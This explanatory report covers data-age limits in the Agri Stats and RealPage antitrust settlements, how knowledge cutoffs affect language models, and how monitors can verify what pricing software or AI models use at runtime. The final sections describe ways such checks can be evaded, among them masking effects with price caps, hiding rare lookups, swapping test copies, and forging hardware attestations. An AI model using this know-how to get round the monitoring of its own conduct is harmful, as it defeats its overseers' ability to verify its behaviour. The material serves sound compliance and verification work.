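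Processors used the reports to predict what their competitors would do. According to the complaint in the Federal Register, the chief executive of Sanderson Farms told investors in 2009 that it made no sense to increase production, because Agri Stats' information showed that nobody else was going to. A 90-day delay would not have made that information useless. The ban on company-level figures probably offers more protection, although an industry average would have supported the executive's point.

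Forecasts raise the same problem, because a company can build a new forecast from old data. Martin (2026) reports in *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* that a separate settlement between Agri Stats and consumers who bought chicken would end some of the company's forecasts and sales reports. The RealPage judgment likewise bars training on forward-looking data about other owners' buildings.

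### What happened when the reports stopped

Agri Stats paused its pork and turkey reports in late 2019 because of private lawsuits, which let the government's economist, Marc Rysman, measure the reports' effect on prices. According to the Justice Department, he found that, after adjusting for other influences, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% when processors stopped taking part. Bacon prices rose by more than 20% after Agri Stats began a bacon programme and fell by about 8.6% after it ended.

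These estimates are evidence that the reports raised prices, but they don't test the age rule. When the pork and turkey reports stopped, processors lost the weekly and monthly figures together, along with the company rankings and the participants' names. Rysman therefore compared a market that had the whole service with one that had none of it. Testing the rule would require a market in which processors kept receiving the same reports, but later. The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because it disrupted meat supplies only a few months after the pause. Because the case settled, no trial tested his adjustments.

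He also found that, in the one or two months after receiving a sales report, chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise the price of a product that the report showed as cheap as to lower the price of one that it showed as expensive. Processors may therefore still have been acting on a report when its data was more than a month old, though he did not measure how the effect changed as the data aged.

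### From a three-month rule to no rule

For years, American companies had a simple answer to the question of how old shared data should be. In 1996 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued policy statements on health care that described a "safety zone" for exchanges of price and cost data. The agencies would not normally challenge an exchange that met these conditions:

- A third party ran the survey.
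- The data was more than three months old.
- Each published figure combined data from at least five providers, none of which accounted for more than 25% of it.
- Nobody could work out what a particular provider charged or paid.

The statements covered only hospitals and other health-care providers, but companies in many other industries came to rely on them.

The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the Commission followed in July. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the Department's Antitrust Division, explained that machine learning and pricing algorithms can make older data more valuable to competitors. A person might learn little from a three-month-old price list, but software can find a pattern across thousands of them.

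Oddly, some of the Agri Stats terms are looser than the safety zone that the Department had abandoned as too generous. The general waiting period is 45 days instead of three months. For reports that cover at least half of US sales, most figures need data from only three processors, and one of them can account for up to 70%. The settlement is stricter in other ways. It bans the sales reports and opens most of the others to buyers. But the age limit doesn't seem to apply Mekki's argument.

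The European Commission has never set a fixed age at which data becomes historical. Its guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that sharing truly historical data is unlikely to lead to collusion, and that how quickly data becomes historical depends on the market. The 2011 version gave the example that data might qualify if its age was several times the average contract length in the industry. With one-year leases, that would mean several years, so RealPage's 12 months would fall well short. In earlier cases, however, including one about British tractor sales, the Commission had treated individual companies' data as historical after one year.

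### How quickly does a number lose its value?

A small calculation shows why one period cannot suit every kind of data. Let x be how far a rival's rent is above or below its long-run average, and let r be the correlation between one month's value and the next. If r is close to 1, the rent changes slowly. If r is 0, this month's value is no guide to next month's. In the simplest model, each month's value is a fraction r of the last one plus an unpredictable change:

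```
x(today) = r × x(1 month ago) + new change
x(today) = r^k × x(k months ago) + all changes since then
share of today's variance explained = (r^k)² = r^(2k)
```

The last line gives the proportion of the variation in today's rent that can be predicted from a value k months old. The rest comes from changes since then. For a slow-moving series with r = 0.98, a 12-month-old value explains 0.98^24, or about 62%, of the variation. For a faster-moving series with r = 0.80, it explains less than 1%.

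The table applies the formula to each of the periods above.

| Data | Typical or minimum age | r = 0.98 | r = 0.90 | r = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agri Stats' old weekly reports | About 10 days | 99% | 94% | 87% |
| Agri Stats' old monthly reports and the new rule | 1.5 months | 94% | 73% | 51% |
| The 1996 safety zone | 3 months | 89% | 53% | 26% |
| RealPage's training records | 12 months | 62% | 8% | Under 1% |
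| RealPage's database snapshots | 16 months | 52% | 3% | Under 1% |
| RealPage's surveys, as of December 2026 | 26 months | 35% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

A value with r = 0.98 takes about 17 months to lose half its predictive power, while one with r = 0.80 takes about six weeks. Ending the weekly meat reports therefore reduces the share explained from 87% to 51% if the figures change quickly, but has almost no effect if they change slowly.

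Percentages of variance can make old data seem more precise than it is. Suppose a rival's rent typically differs from its long-run average by about $100. With r = 0.98, knowing the rent from 45 days ago reduces the typical error in guessing today's rent from $100 to $24, while knowing the rent from a year ago reduces it only to $62. The year-old rent still helps, but it is too imprecise for matching the rival's rent to the dollar.

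These correlations are illustrations, not estimates from RealPage's data, and real rents don't follow such a simple model. Rents tend to rise over time, but anyone can correct for that with a published rent index. They also vary with the seasons, so a record from a year ago can be a better guide to today's rents than one from six months ago. Both patterns make old rents more useful than the formula suggests. A sudden shock, such as a large employer leaving town, makes them less useful.

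### Prices age faster than the rules learned from them

So far the calculation has treated old data as a substitute for a current price. But a model trained on old leases mainly learns how tenants respond, and those responses may change much more slowly than prices do.

In the earlier example, a landlord who needs 15 applications a month gets 20 by matching the rival's rent and loses five for every $100 above it. The rival now charges $2,000, so the right price is $2,100. Suppose first that the program knows the rule but has only last year's figure for the rival's rent, $1,900. It recommends $2,000, which is $100 too low.

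Now suppose the program has the rival's current rent but learned its rule from last year's leases. Over the year tenants have become more sensitive to price, so the landlord now loses six applications for every $100 instead of five. The right price has fallen to about $2,083, but the program still recommends $2,100. This 20% change in sensitivity causes an error of only $17, while in the first case a change of about 5% in the rival's rent caused an error of $100.

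RealPage's old schedule of three or four retrainings a year also suggests that what a model learns about tenants' responses stays useful for months. If those responses had changed as quickly as rents, the product would have been unreliable between retrainings. But responses can shift abruptly, and a model that had learned how city tenants behaved in 2019 would have been a poor guide to 2020.

The 12-month rule applies to training, where a model mostly learns things that age slowly, so it probably removes little of what RealPage's models can learn from rivals' records. It is more useful for stopping RealPage from getting around the runtime ban by retraining every night on recent leases. If local rents were changing quickly, a delay of two or three months would already make that much less attractive, but when rents change slowly, even year-old leases are still quite informative.

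### Old private records and current public data

The American Antitrust Institute asks whether RealPage could make up for the age of its private records by adding current public data. It notes that the US government publishes figures on construction, vacancies and rents, and that Zillow, a property website, provides monthly data on local rents and the number of homes available. It suspects that RealPage may have accepted the limits on training because it knew a way around them.

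An old private record can still help a pricing program when combined with current public data. Suppose that a year ago a rival landlord advertised an apartment at $1,950 and signed a lease at $1,900. Today it advertises the same kind of apartment at $2,050, and the true signed rent is $2,000. Using only the old lease, the program would estimate $1,900, and using only the current advertisement, it would estimate $2,050. But if it knows that this landlord usually gives a $50 discount, it can subtract that from today's advertised price and get $2,000. The old lease still helps because the landlord's discounting habit may not change for years, while the advertised price, which goes out of date quickly, is available from a public source.

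The RealPage judgment prevents this particular calculation. The software may not consult the rival's old lease at runtime. AI Supply II, the only model that may train on rivals' rents, cannot learn anything as local as one Nashville landlord's discounts.

The judgment allows a looser combination, in which RealPage can learn general responses from old private records and apply them at runtime to today's advertised rents and the landlord's own current vacancies. This may also explain why RealPage would accept limits that seem to make its product worse at predicting local demand, a question the Institute raises. If the general responses change little over time and the product gets current local facts at runtime, it may not get much worse.

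How much the old records add will depend on how good the public data is. In a heading of its amended complaint (Federal Register, 2025), the government describes RealPage's lease records as "fundamentally different" from other data available to landlords. That claim is most convincing for renewals, which AI Supply II predicts. The judgment therefore allows RealPage to train on old private rents where public data is the weakest substitute.

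The public data in the combination can also be more detailed than anything a renter would see. Under the Justice Department's proposed judgment for Willow Bridge, a property manager with its own pricing software, information does not become nonpublic merely because a third party sells it by subscription. A company with a large data budget could therefore have detailed, current data on local rents without using anything the settlement treats as nonpublic. RealPage's judgment has no such sentence in its definition of public data.

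### What research has tested

No published study appears to have measured how much the 12-month rule reduces a rent-pricing system's accuracy or how it affects rents.

The closest work is a 2024 paper by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, which compares apartment buildings that adopted pricing software with buildings that did not. Calder-Wang and Kim found that adopters lowered rents faster when demand was weak and raised them faster when it was strong, and found evidence that rents were higher where more buildings used the software. The American Antitrust Institute uses the first finding to argue that old and less local training data should make the software slower to detect a downturn.

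The paper can't confirm that. The buildings it studied used the software vendors sold before the settlement, so the results don't separate the effect of recent training data from that of current records at runtime. A landlord's own vacancies would quickly reveal a downturn, even if the model had been trained on old leases.

Anyone with RealPage's records could easily test this directly by training three versions of the same model: one on all leases up to yesterday, one on leases at least 12 months old, and one with no other owners' leases. Each version would then predict the same new set of renewals and applications, first with current public listings and then without them. The difference in accuracy between the first two versions would show how much the waiting period reduces accuracy. The difference between the second and third, which matters most for competition, would show how much competitors'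 old records still help landlords.

The settlements also allow a rough comparison between products on the market. According to the Justice Department (2025), Cortland, a large landlord, had to replace RealPage's software with its own, which is barred from using other companies' nonpublic data in training or at runtime. If Cortland's software predicts demand about as well as RealPage's retrained models do, old private records probably add little. But the two products differ in many other ways, and Cortland has far more of its own leases to learn from than a small landlord does.

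## Does an old knowledge cutoff limit a language model?

A language model with an old knowledge cutoff can't recall recent facts, but it can find many of them through search. Similarly, a pricing model trained on year-old leases can still recommend sensible rents if it receives current vacancies and advertised prices at runtime. There is much less evidence that an old cutoff alone harms a language model's forecasting or reasoning, although most experiments can't fully separate the effect of older training text from the effect of less training text.

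### Why the effective cutoff differs from the stated one

A language model has a knowledge cutoff because its developers have to stop collecting text before they train it. The date they publish is usually that of the newest text, but even a new crawl of the web includes old pages.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) compared language models' stated and effective knowledge cutoffs using monthly versions, from 2016 to 2023, of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles. They calculated each model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, on every version. They took the date of the version with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

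RedPajama, an open model, trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Its training data also contained older copies of the same articles from web crawls, and more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents predated 2023. Software that removes duplicates missed many of these copies, some of which differed only slightly. Pythia's effective cutoff matched the date of its Wikipedia copy, March 2020, because its training data included that copy three times.

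The cutoff can also be gradual. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and looked for event dates at which scores suddenly dropped. Claude Sonnet 4, whose cutoff Anthropic gives as January 2025, averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its score dropped starting with events in September 2023.

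Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the steps reflect separate stages of training. The web may also have contained less about the newest events when the developers collected their training data. Refusals also complicate the measurement, because Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly half the questions in its middle period and may have known some of the answers. The date of the newest training document is a better standard for a rule than the effective cutoff, because the effective cutoff varies by subject and a developer can measure it only after training.

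### Recalling recent facts

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), an early controlled experiment, compared models of the same design trained on equal amounts of text. One model's text ended in September 2017, while the other's included articles from 2018 and 2019. On unseen articles from those two years, the model with the earlier cutoff had up to 16% higher perplexity, and the gap widened as the articles got newer. It widened fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. A model with 60% more weights got worse just as quickly on newer articles.

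The team also tested models on who held various government posts in 2019. Accuracy was substantially lower for models whose training text ended longer before that year. But an older cutoff made no difference when the answer was in the context. Given news articles from 2009 and questions about them, a model trained on text through 2008 scored the same as one trained on text through 2009.

The cutoff still limits what newer models can recall. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), every model scored below 2% without search on questions about recent and obscure facts, compared with 20–44% on an older set of questions.

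Some facts change too fast for even a recent cutoff to cover them. *LiveSearch* (2026) tracked a set of financial questions over three consecutive days, and the correct answer changed for 70% of them. A model trained last month needs to look up such answers just as much as one trained in 2020.

### Forecasting

*FOReCAst* (2025) found that models' forecasts did not get systematically worse for events further past their knowledge cutoffs. This is only weak evidence that a cutoff's age doesn't matter, because some of the models were as old as GPT-2 and may have been too poor at forecasting for a decline to show.

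A stock-market experiment is closer to the situation a rule would create, because it combined old training with current input. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models on web text in date order and saved a version after each year's text from 2013 to 2024. They used each version to convert the following year's financial news into lists of numbers, then used a separate formula to build a stock portfolio from those numbers. For comparison, they repeated this with the final version, which had trained on text written years after the news.

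The portfolios from the older versions earned about the same return for their risk as those from the final version. More recent training added little when the models received current news. However, the models only had to represent the news in a useful form, and the formula made the predictions.

More information doesn't reliably improve a forecast. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that adding recent news to the context improved some forecasts and worsened others, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that giving models relevant earlier research helped them predict scientific developments after their cutoffs, but they still did poorly, so missing knowledge explained only part of their poor performance.

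### Reasoning and coding

Kelly and colleagues also tested their models on common sense and elementary science. Their largest 2024 version averaged 58.1% across seven tests, compared with 66.1% for Meta's LLaMA-7B, which had no date restriction. An old cutoff can't have caused this gap, because LLaMA's web text was older, from crawls made between 2017 and 2020. LLaMA had nearly twice as many weights, and Kelly and colleagues attribute most of the gap between date-restricted and ordinary models to scale.

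Models trained only on very old text provide a harsher test. Levine and colleagues compared talkie, their 13-billion-weight model trained on text from before 1931, with a "modern twin" of the same design trained on web text with the same amount of computation. Talkie did worse on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy.

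Poor scans may account for some of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, models learned 30% as efficiently from raw scanned text as from human-transcribed text. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

The wording of a test can also put a model with an old cutoff at a disadvantage. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene and guessing would score 25%. Before testing, they removed questions that depended on modern life and rewrote some of the rest in the style of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

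| Model | Training text ends | Modern wording | Old-fashioned wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Rewriting the questions reduced the modern model's lead over talkie from 15 points to less than two, although talkie has about three times as many weights.

Talkie also does badly on subjects where its cutoff shouldn't matter. In *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, Talkie's conversational version scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Talkie's weakness is therefore due in large part to how little text it trained on. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1930 cutoff limits a model's general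 ability because so little earlier text survives, but a 2020 cutoff leaves developers with most of the modern web.

Programming skill goes out of date more slowly than knowledge of particular tools. *KCoEvo* (2026) cites evidence that models often recommend functions that a software library's maintainers have marked obsolete. It also describes systems that improve accuracy by giving the model documentation for the right version of the library.

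### How much does search recover?

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models with and without web search on difficult questions about changing facts. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
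| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% |

Search reduced GPT-5.4's wrong answers by about two-fifths, and newer models may do better. To find out why errors remained, the team took the questions that the two best models got wrong and gave the models only the documents they needed. If a model then answered correctly, the team put the other search results back. The most common problem was that a model could answer from the right documents alone but went wrong when it also saw the others.

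Up-to-date pages can also mislead a model. Suppose someone asks who has won the most Grammys for Album of the Year, counting sound engineers. A recent page that lists Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins is accurate, but it answers a different question. A model that just relies on the newest page will get this wrong.

Search seems to work less well on facts newer than a model's training data. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) tested small models on facts added to Wikidata, a public database, in late 2021 and in mid-2025. One model trained to use search scored 44.9% on the older facts and 18.8% on the newer ones. The model may have learned some of the older facts in training, and the web may have had more pages about them.

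Search helps less when a question depends mainly on reasoning and established knowledge. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) reports that search raised GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, only from 24.8% to 30.7%.

### What the model does not know to look for

A model can use search to fill a gap in its knowledge only if it detects the gap. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed medical attention. Without expressing doubt, the model relied on older, less protective American thresholds, although the EU had adopted 15 micrograms as its limit in February 2024. A similar model with a search tool might not have searched, because the question did not mention a recent change.

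New concepts cause the same difficulty. In experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues, the older model's perplexity on a new word averaged 695 at its first appearance in an article. At the second appearance, it fell to 76 if the first was still in the model's context, but was 2,719 if the first had dropped out. The model could reuse a new term, but only if its context already contained that term.

If talkie had a modern search engine and were asked to design a smaller radio, it would probably search for better vacuum tubes, because the word "transistor" isn't in its training data. A broad search might turn up the word, but talkie would then have to learn decades of electronics from its context, and the earlier Python tests showed that it's hard to acquire a skill that way.

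### Later information in old training sets

Choosing a cutoff date does not by itself keep later material out of a training set. An early version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws from the New Deal. The current version can still give some details of the Second World War. Later information can get in through a wrong date in a library catalogue or a modern introduction to an old book. Modern software for reading scanned pages can also insert facts that are not on the page.

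TypewriterLM's leaks included information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to library records, which sometimes date a journal by the year its first volume appeared. Volumes from long after 1913 had therefore passed the date filter.

Fine-tuning can also introduce influences from after the cutoff. Levine and colleagues used a Claude model to judge talkie's answers during training, and an early version wrote in listicles. To avoid such influences, Luo and colleagues built the answers in TypewriterLM's fine-tuning data using only words from old documents and a short list of common function words.

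Researchers can look for leaks by measuring how surprising a model finds descriptions of dated events:

```
surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the description) / length in bytes
```

A model's surprise should rise for events after its cutoff. It rose for TypewriterLM and talkie but stayed roughly flat for a modern Llama model used as a control. This method can reveal widespread leakage but may miss a single fact, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 events. One version of TypewriterLM showed some knowledge of 0.6% of the events after 1913.

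That result is less reassuring than it looks because the same version showed some knowledge of only 20.3% of the events before 1913. A model that can't recall most of what it was supposed to learn won't show much knowledge of material that leaked into its training data. More capable models could make better use of the same leaked material.

### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis thinks success would show that the system had reached human-level general intelligence. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions one recent attempt, Machina Mirabilis, but treats the question as open.

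The test needs a strong model with no knowledge of later physics, which is hard to build because old text is scarce. Disguising the problem for a modern model doesn't work well either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a modern model pairs of rival theories and asked which one reinterpreted the existing evidence. The model was right 87% of the time when the theories had their usual names and 48% of the time when they were disguised, no better than guessing. Even then, it got special relativity right every time because the formula revealed which theory it was.

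Another approach is to invent laws that no model could have read about. In *Unsatz* (2026), models ran experiments in 80 simulated worlds and tried to work out the equations behind them. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 in 38. Current models can therefore discover some laws they have never seen. But they do so with a century of mathematics and science that a 1911 model would lack, so the results don't settle Hassabis's question.

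### What would a rule imposing an old cutoff limit?

Suppose a regulator required all of a new model's training text, including the text for fine-tuning, to date from before 2021. If the model could still search the web, the rule would mainly make it slower and less reliable on recent subjects. It would miss changes it didn't know to look for, and it would need documentation to use new software. The age of the text would probably do little harm to its general reasoning. Losing newer fine-tuning data, such as worked solutions written by recent models, might do more harm. Such data can also contain knowledge from after the cutoff.

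Adding a runtime restriction with the same cutoff date would cut the model off from later facts unless a user typed them in. The effect would vary widely between tasks. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) imposed strict time limits on models that ranked stocks, estimated basketball salaries and predicted legal outcomes. The loss of accuracy depended on how much each task relied on later information. A system under both restrictions would help little with current news or tax advice, but it could still translate a letter or check a proof.

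The runtime restriction would also need more than a search engine's date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions and found major information from after the cutoff date for 71% of them, often because someone had updated an old page. Saved, dated copies of the web work much better. When *OWE-Bench* (2026) used them, only 3 of 300 searches for research papers returned material that was too new or impossible to date.

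An old cutoff is therefore a poor way to make a model less capable in general, unless it is so old that it leaves developers with too little training text. It can keep a dangerous discovery published after the cutoff from the model, provided the runtime restriction holds. For dangerous knowledge that was already public, filtering the training data by topic is more useful.

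## How can anyone check what a model consults at runtime?

A runtime restriction is useful only if someone outside the company can tell when the system breaks it. To check compliance, the rent-pricing settlements rely mostly on a monitor, government inspectors, and company officers who certify it. Technical checks can give stronger evidence of what the software did. Neither approach reliably shows where a landlord got a number before typing it in.

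### What RealPage's monitor can see

Under the Justice Department's proposed judgment for RealPage, the government selects a monitor and the court approves the choice. RealPage pays the monitor and can object to the monitor's actions only for malfeasance. The monitor can interview employees and obtain the software's code and pseudocode (a plain-language description of the code's steps). RealPage must also hand over documents showing how it trains its models and how the software sets prices at runtime.

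The judgment gives the monitor full access to RealPage's records and facilities and allows the monitor to take any steps that the monitor and the government consider necessary. Although it does not expressly let the monitor run the software on test records, the monitor could therefore probably include such tests in the yearly work plan, which needs the government's approval.

The American Antitrust Institute asked for a monitor with the necessary expertise. The judgment sets no technical qualifications, though the monitor can hire consultants at RealPage's expense.

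The monitor serves for three years from the completion of the first work plan, and the government can add up to 18 months. If the judgment runs for its full seven years, there will be no monitor for at least two and a half of them. The government itself has the right to inspect code and documents for as long as the judgment lasts.

The monitor's reports are largely confidential, so renters may never learn whether the monitor found RealPage using a rival's lease. The government can share the reports within the federal executive branch, use them in its own court cases, or release them where the law requires.

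It is unclear whether the court has appointed a monitor. The government has to apply for the appointment, and the judgment sets no deadline. The court seems to have approved the settlement in May 2026, although Willow Bridge's settlement that July used conditional wording. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported that a federal judge had approved it. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes the approval as final in its title but "preliminary" in its summary.

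### Certificates

RealPage's general counsel must certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company has followed the data rules. The antitrust compliance officer must also certify that RealPage has taken "reasonable steps" to follow the age limit on training data.

The compliance officer's scheduled audits cover certain software features and the use of other owners' records for new buildings. No scheduled audit covers the general ban on using rivals' records at runtime, which is odd because that ban is central to the settlement. The monitor can make up for this omission, but only for a few years. After that, the general counsel's certificate will depend heavily on what RealPage's engineers report.

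Greystar and Willow Bridge, two of the landlords that settled, can avoid a monitor by getting a certificate for any outside pricing software they use. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina entered Greystar's final judgment in March 2026. For products other than RealPage's, the vendor must certify that the software meets the limits on training and runtime data in either the settlement or RealPage's judgment. Greystar needs no certificate for RealPage's products once the court has entered RealPage's judgment, so RealPage's monitor oversees those products.

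The vendor has an interest in certifying its own product, and Greystar's judgment does not require an independent test. A false certificate could still lead to a monitor, because the government can ask for one if a court finds that Greystar has violated the judgment.

Willow Bridge's proposed settlement is similar. The company's own pricing software does not trigger the appointment of a monitor, but the Justice Department may inspect the software's code and documents about its training and runtime operation. Willow Bridge's compliance officer must also audit employees every year, including a random selection of those who manage properties.

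### Changing one record

A more direct test is to change a rival's record, keep everything else the same, and see whether the recommendation changes:

```
effect = recommendation with the changed record
         − recommendation with the original record
```

Suppose the monitor has a copy of the pricing software and a snapshot of last night's data. The rival across the street signed a lease last month at $2,000. The monitor changes that rent to $2,200 and runs the software again, without changing the landlord's vacancies or the rival's advertised price. The recommendation will rise from $2,100 to $2,300 if the software uses the lease as the program in the earlier example did, but will stay the same if the software follows the runtime ban.

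The weights must also stay the same. If the software retrained on the changed lease between the two runs, the monitor couldn't tell whether a new recommendation came from learning or lookup.

The monitor should also change something the software is allowed to use, such as the landlord's own vacancies. If that has no effect either, the test copy may not be properly connected to its data, and the result for the rival's lease would mean little.

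The clearest test uses an established building, changes only the record that RealPage got from the rival, and checks whether the recommendation changes. In other tests, a changed recommendation might not indicate a violation, because the runtime ban has exceptions for new buildings and old market surveys and does not cover typed-in rents.

A similar test works for a chatbot with a retrieval store. The tester changes the rent in a stored lease to an unusual figure, such as $2,137, and asks the chatbot what the rent is. If the chatbot answers $2,137, it almost certainly consulted the store. Any other answer is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the model may have received the lease and still answered from its weights. The tester also has to ask several times, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

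### What the changed-record test can miss

A limit on daily price changes can hide the effect of a rival's rent. Suppose yesterday's recommendation was $2,000 and the landlord has capped daily changes at 2%. With the rival at $2,000 the software calculates $2,100, and with the rival at $2,200 it calculates $2,300. The cap reduces both to $2,040, so the test shows no difference. Lowering the rival's rent to $1,800 would reveal the effect, because the software would then calculate $1,900 and recommend $1,960, the lowest price the cap allows. The monitor should change records in both directions and check the prices the software calculates before applying the cap.

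Information can also reach the recommendation indirectly. If the software saved an average of local rents last week, changing the original lease today will not change that average. To detect the lease's influence, the monitor has to change the lease and then rerun every calculation that might have used it.

Some software consults a source only in unusual conditions. For example, RealPage's software has a separate rule for floor plans that have reached their target occupancy. If that rule used rivals' records, a test on a half-empty building would not reveal the lookup. If a forbidden lookup happened in one of every 1,000 pricing runs, 300 randomly chosen tests would have a 74% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of catching it would require about 3,000 tests. Reading the code can be much faster, because it shows the monitor which conditions to test.

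Finally, the test copy may differ from the software that landlords use. A company could remove a forbidden data source from the copy it gives the monitor, or an engineer could forget to install the latest update.

The monitor can test whether the live software needs the forbidden records by collecting real recommendations from landlords and trying to reproduce them on a copy that contains none of those records. If the results match to the dollar, the live software did not need the records to produce those recommendations. Exact matches should be feasible for much of a pricing product. The judgment mentions random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, and a finished random forest always gives the same output for the same input.

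This replay also makes rare lookups easier to find, because the monitor can check thousands of real recommendations automatically. But RealPage would have to keep a snapshot of the data behind each recommendation. The Justice Department can bring a case up to four years after the judgment expires, so a snapshot from the judgment's first year could still be needed a decade later.

### Permissions, logs and data labels

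A company can also build checks into the database or retrieval store, the simplest being an access control that stops the pricing software's account from reading other owners' records. The monitor can inspect the permissions and try a forbidden search. But an administrator could grant access for an hour each night, or copy the records somewhere the software can read them.

An access log records the time of each lookup, the account that made it, the records it returned and the recommendation they contributed to. The database should write the log, because pricing software could omit a hidden lookup from its own log.

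A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from data and that changes if the data changes. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous one:

```
fingerprint(n) = Hash(fingerprint(n − 1), entry(n))
```

If someone changes Monday's entry on Friday, Monday's fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. An administrator could recalculate the whole chain, so the company should send the latest fingerprint to the monitor every day. The monitor can then detect any change to earlier entries without storing anyone's rents. The fingerprints cannot reveal a lookup that the database never logged.

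Data-flow tracking follows information after the software has read it. Each record has a label with its owner, date and source, and the software copies that label to anything it calculates from the record. An average of three landlords' rents would have all three landlords' labels. Before making a recommendation, the software checks the labels and rejects any figure the rules do not allow. This would catch the saved average that the changed-record test missed.

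Labels are less informative once a model has trained on the data. RealPage may train its models on some of its clients' old records, so the weights would carry those clients' labels, and the software would need an exception to use the weights. Language models have a similar problem at runtime. Any passage in the context might have influenced the answer, so a cautious system has to apply every passage's labels to the answer.

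| Check | What it shows | Who could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Which accounts can read the records | An administrator who changes permissions or copies the records |
| Ordinary log | Which records each account read | Anyone who can edit or switch off the log |
| Tamper-evident log | Whether anyone changed earlier entries | Someone who reads the records without using the logged database |
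| Data labels | Which sources contributed to a figure | An engineer who changes the labelling rules, or a user who retypes the data |

### Proving which program ran

All these checks depend on the company running the software it showed the monitor. Attestation provides evidence of this from the computer's hardware. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the computer's administrator cannot read or change. A check has four steps:

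1. The monitor inspects the code and weights and records their fingerprint.
2. When the company starts the program, the processor calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The monitor sends a random number. The processor signs the number and the fingerprint with a secret key, so the company cannot reuse an old reply.
4. The monitor checks the signature against the chip maker's records and compares the two fingerprints.

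The program can also calculate a fingerprint of the data it reads and include it in the signed message. The monitor can then check that the program received the data recorded in the log. But a match is reassuring only if the monitor has read the code carefully, and the code needs to be inspected again after every software update.

Protected hardware slows language models modestly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that it reduced the number of tokens produced per second by less than 10% on ordinary processors and by 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 chips.

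Physical access is a more serious weakness. *TEE.fail* (2025) described a device that sits between a processor and its memory and costs less than $1,000 to build. Researchers used it to extract secret keys from protected systems made by Intel and AMD, which let them forge attestations. The company under inspection often owns the computers, so it may have the access this attack needs. Running the software in an independent data centre would reduce the risk.

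### Checking that a model produced an output

Someone who has the model's weights and the full context can also check the output by running the model again and comparing the results. But an honest company's output may not match exactly, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and language models usually choose each word partly at random.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer. The checker runs the same text through the model and tests whether the new calculations are close enough to the fingerprint, allowing for rounding differences. In the experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. The fingerprint was 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Checking was up to 100 times as fast as producing the original answer, because the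 model can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) also controls the random choices. The company and the checker use the same random seed, a number that determines those choices, so the checker should be able to predict an honest answer almost entirely. After 300 tokens, the method distinguished a normal model from one compressed to 4-bit weights almost perfectly. It needed only two tokens when it also used a fingerprint of the internal calculations.

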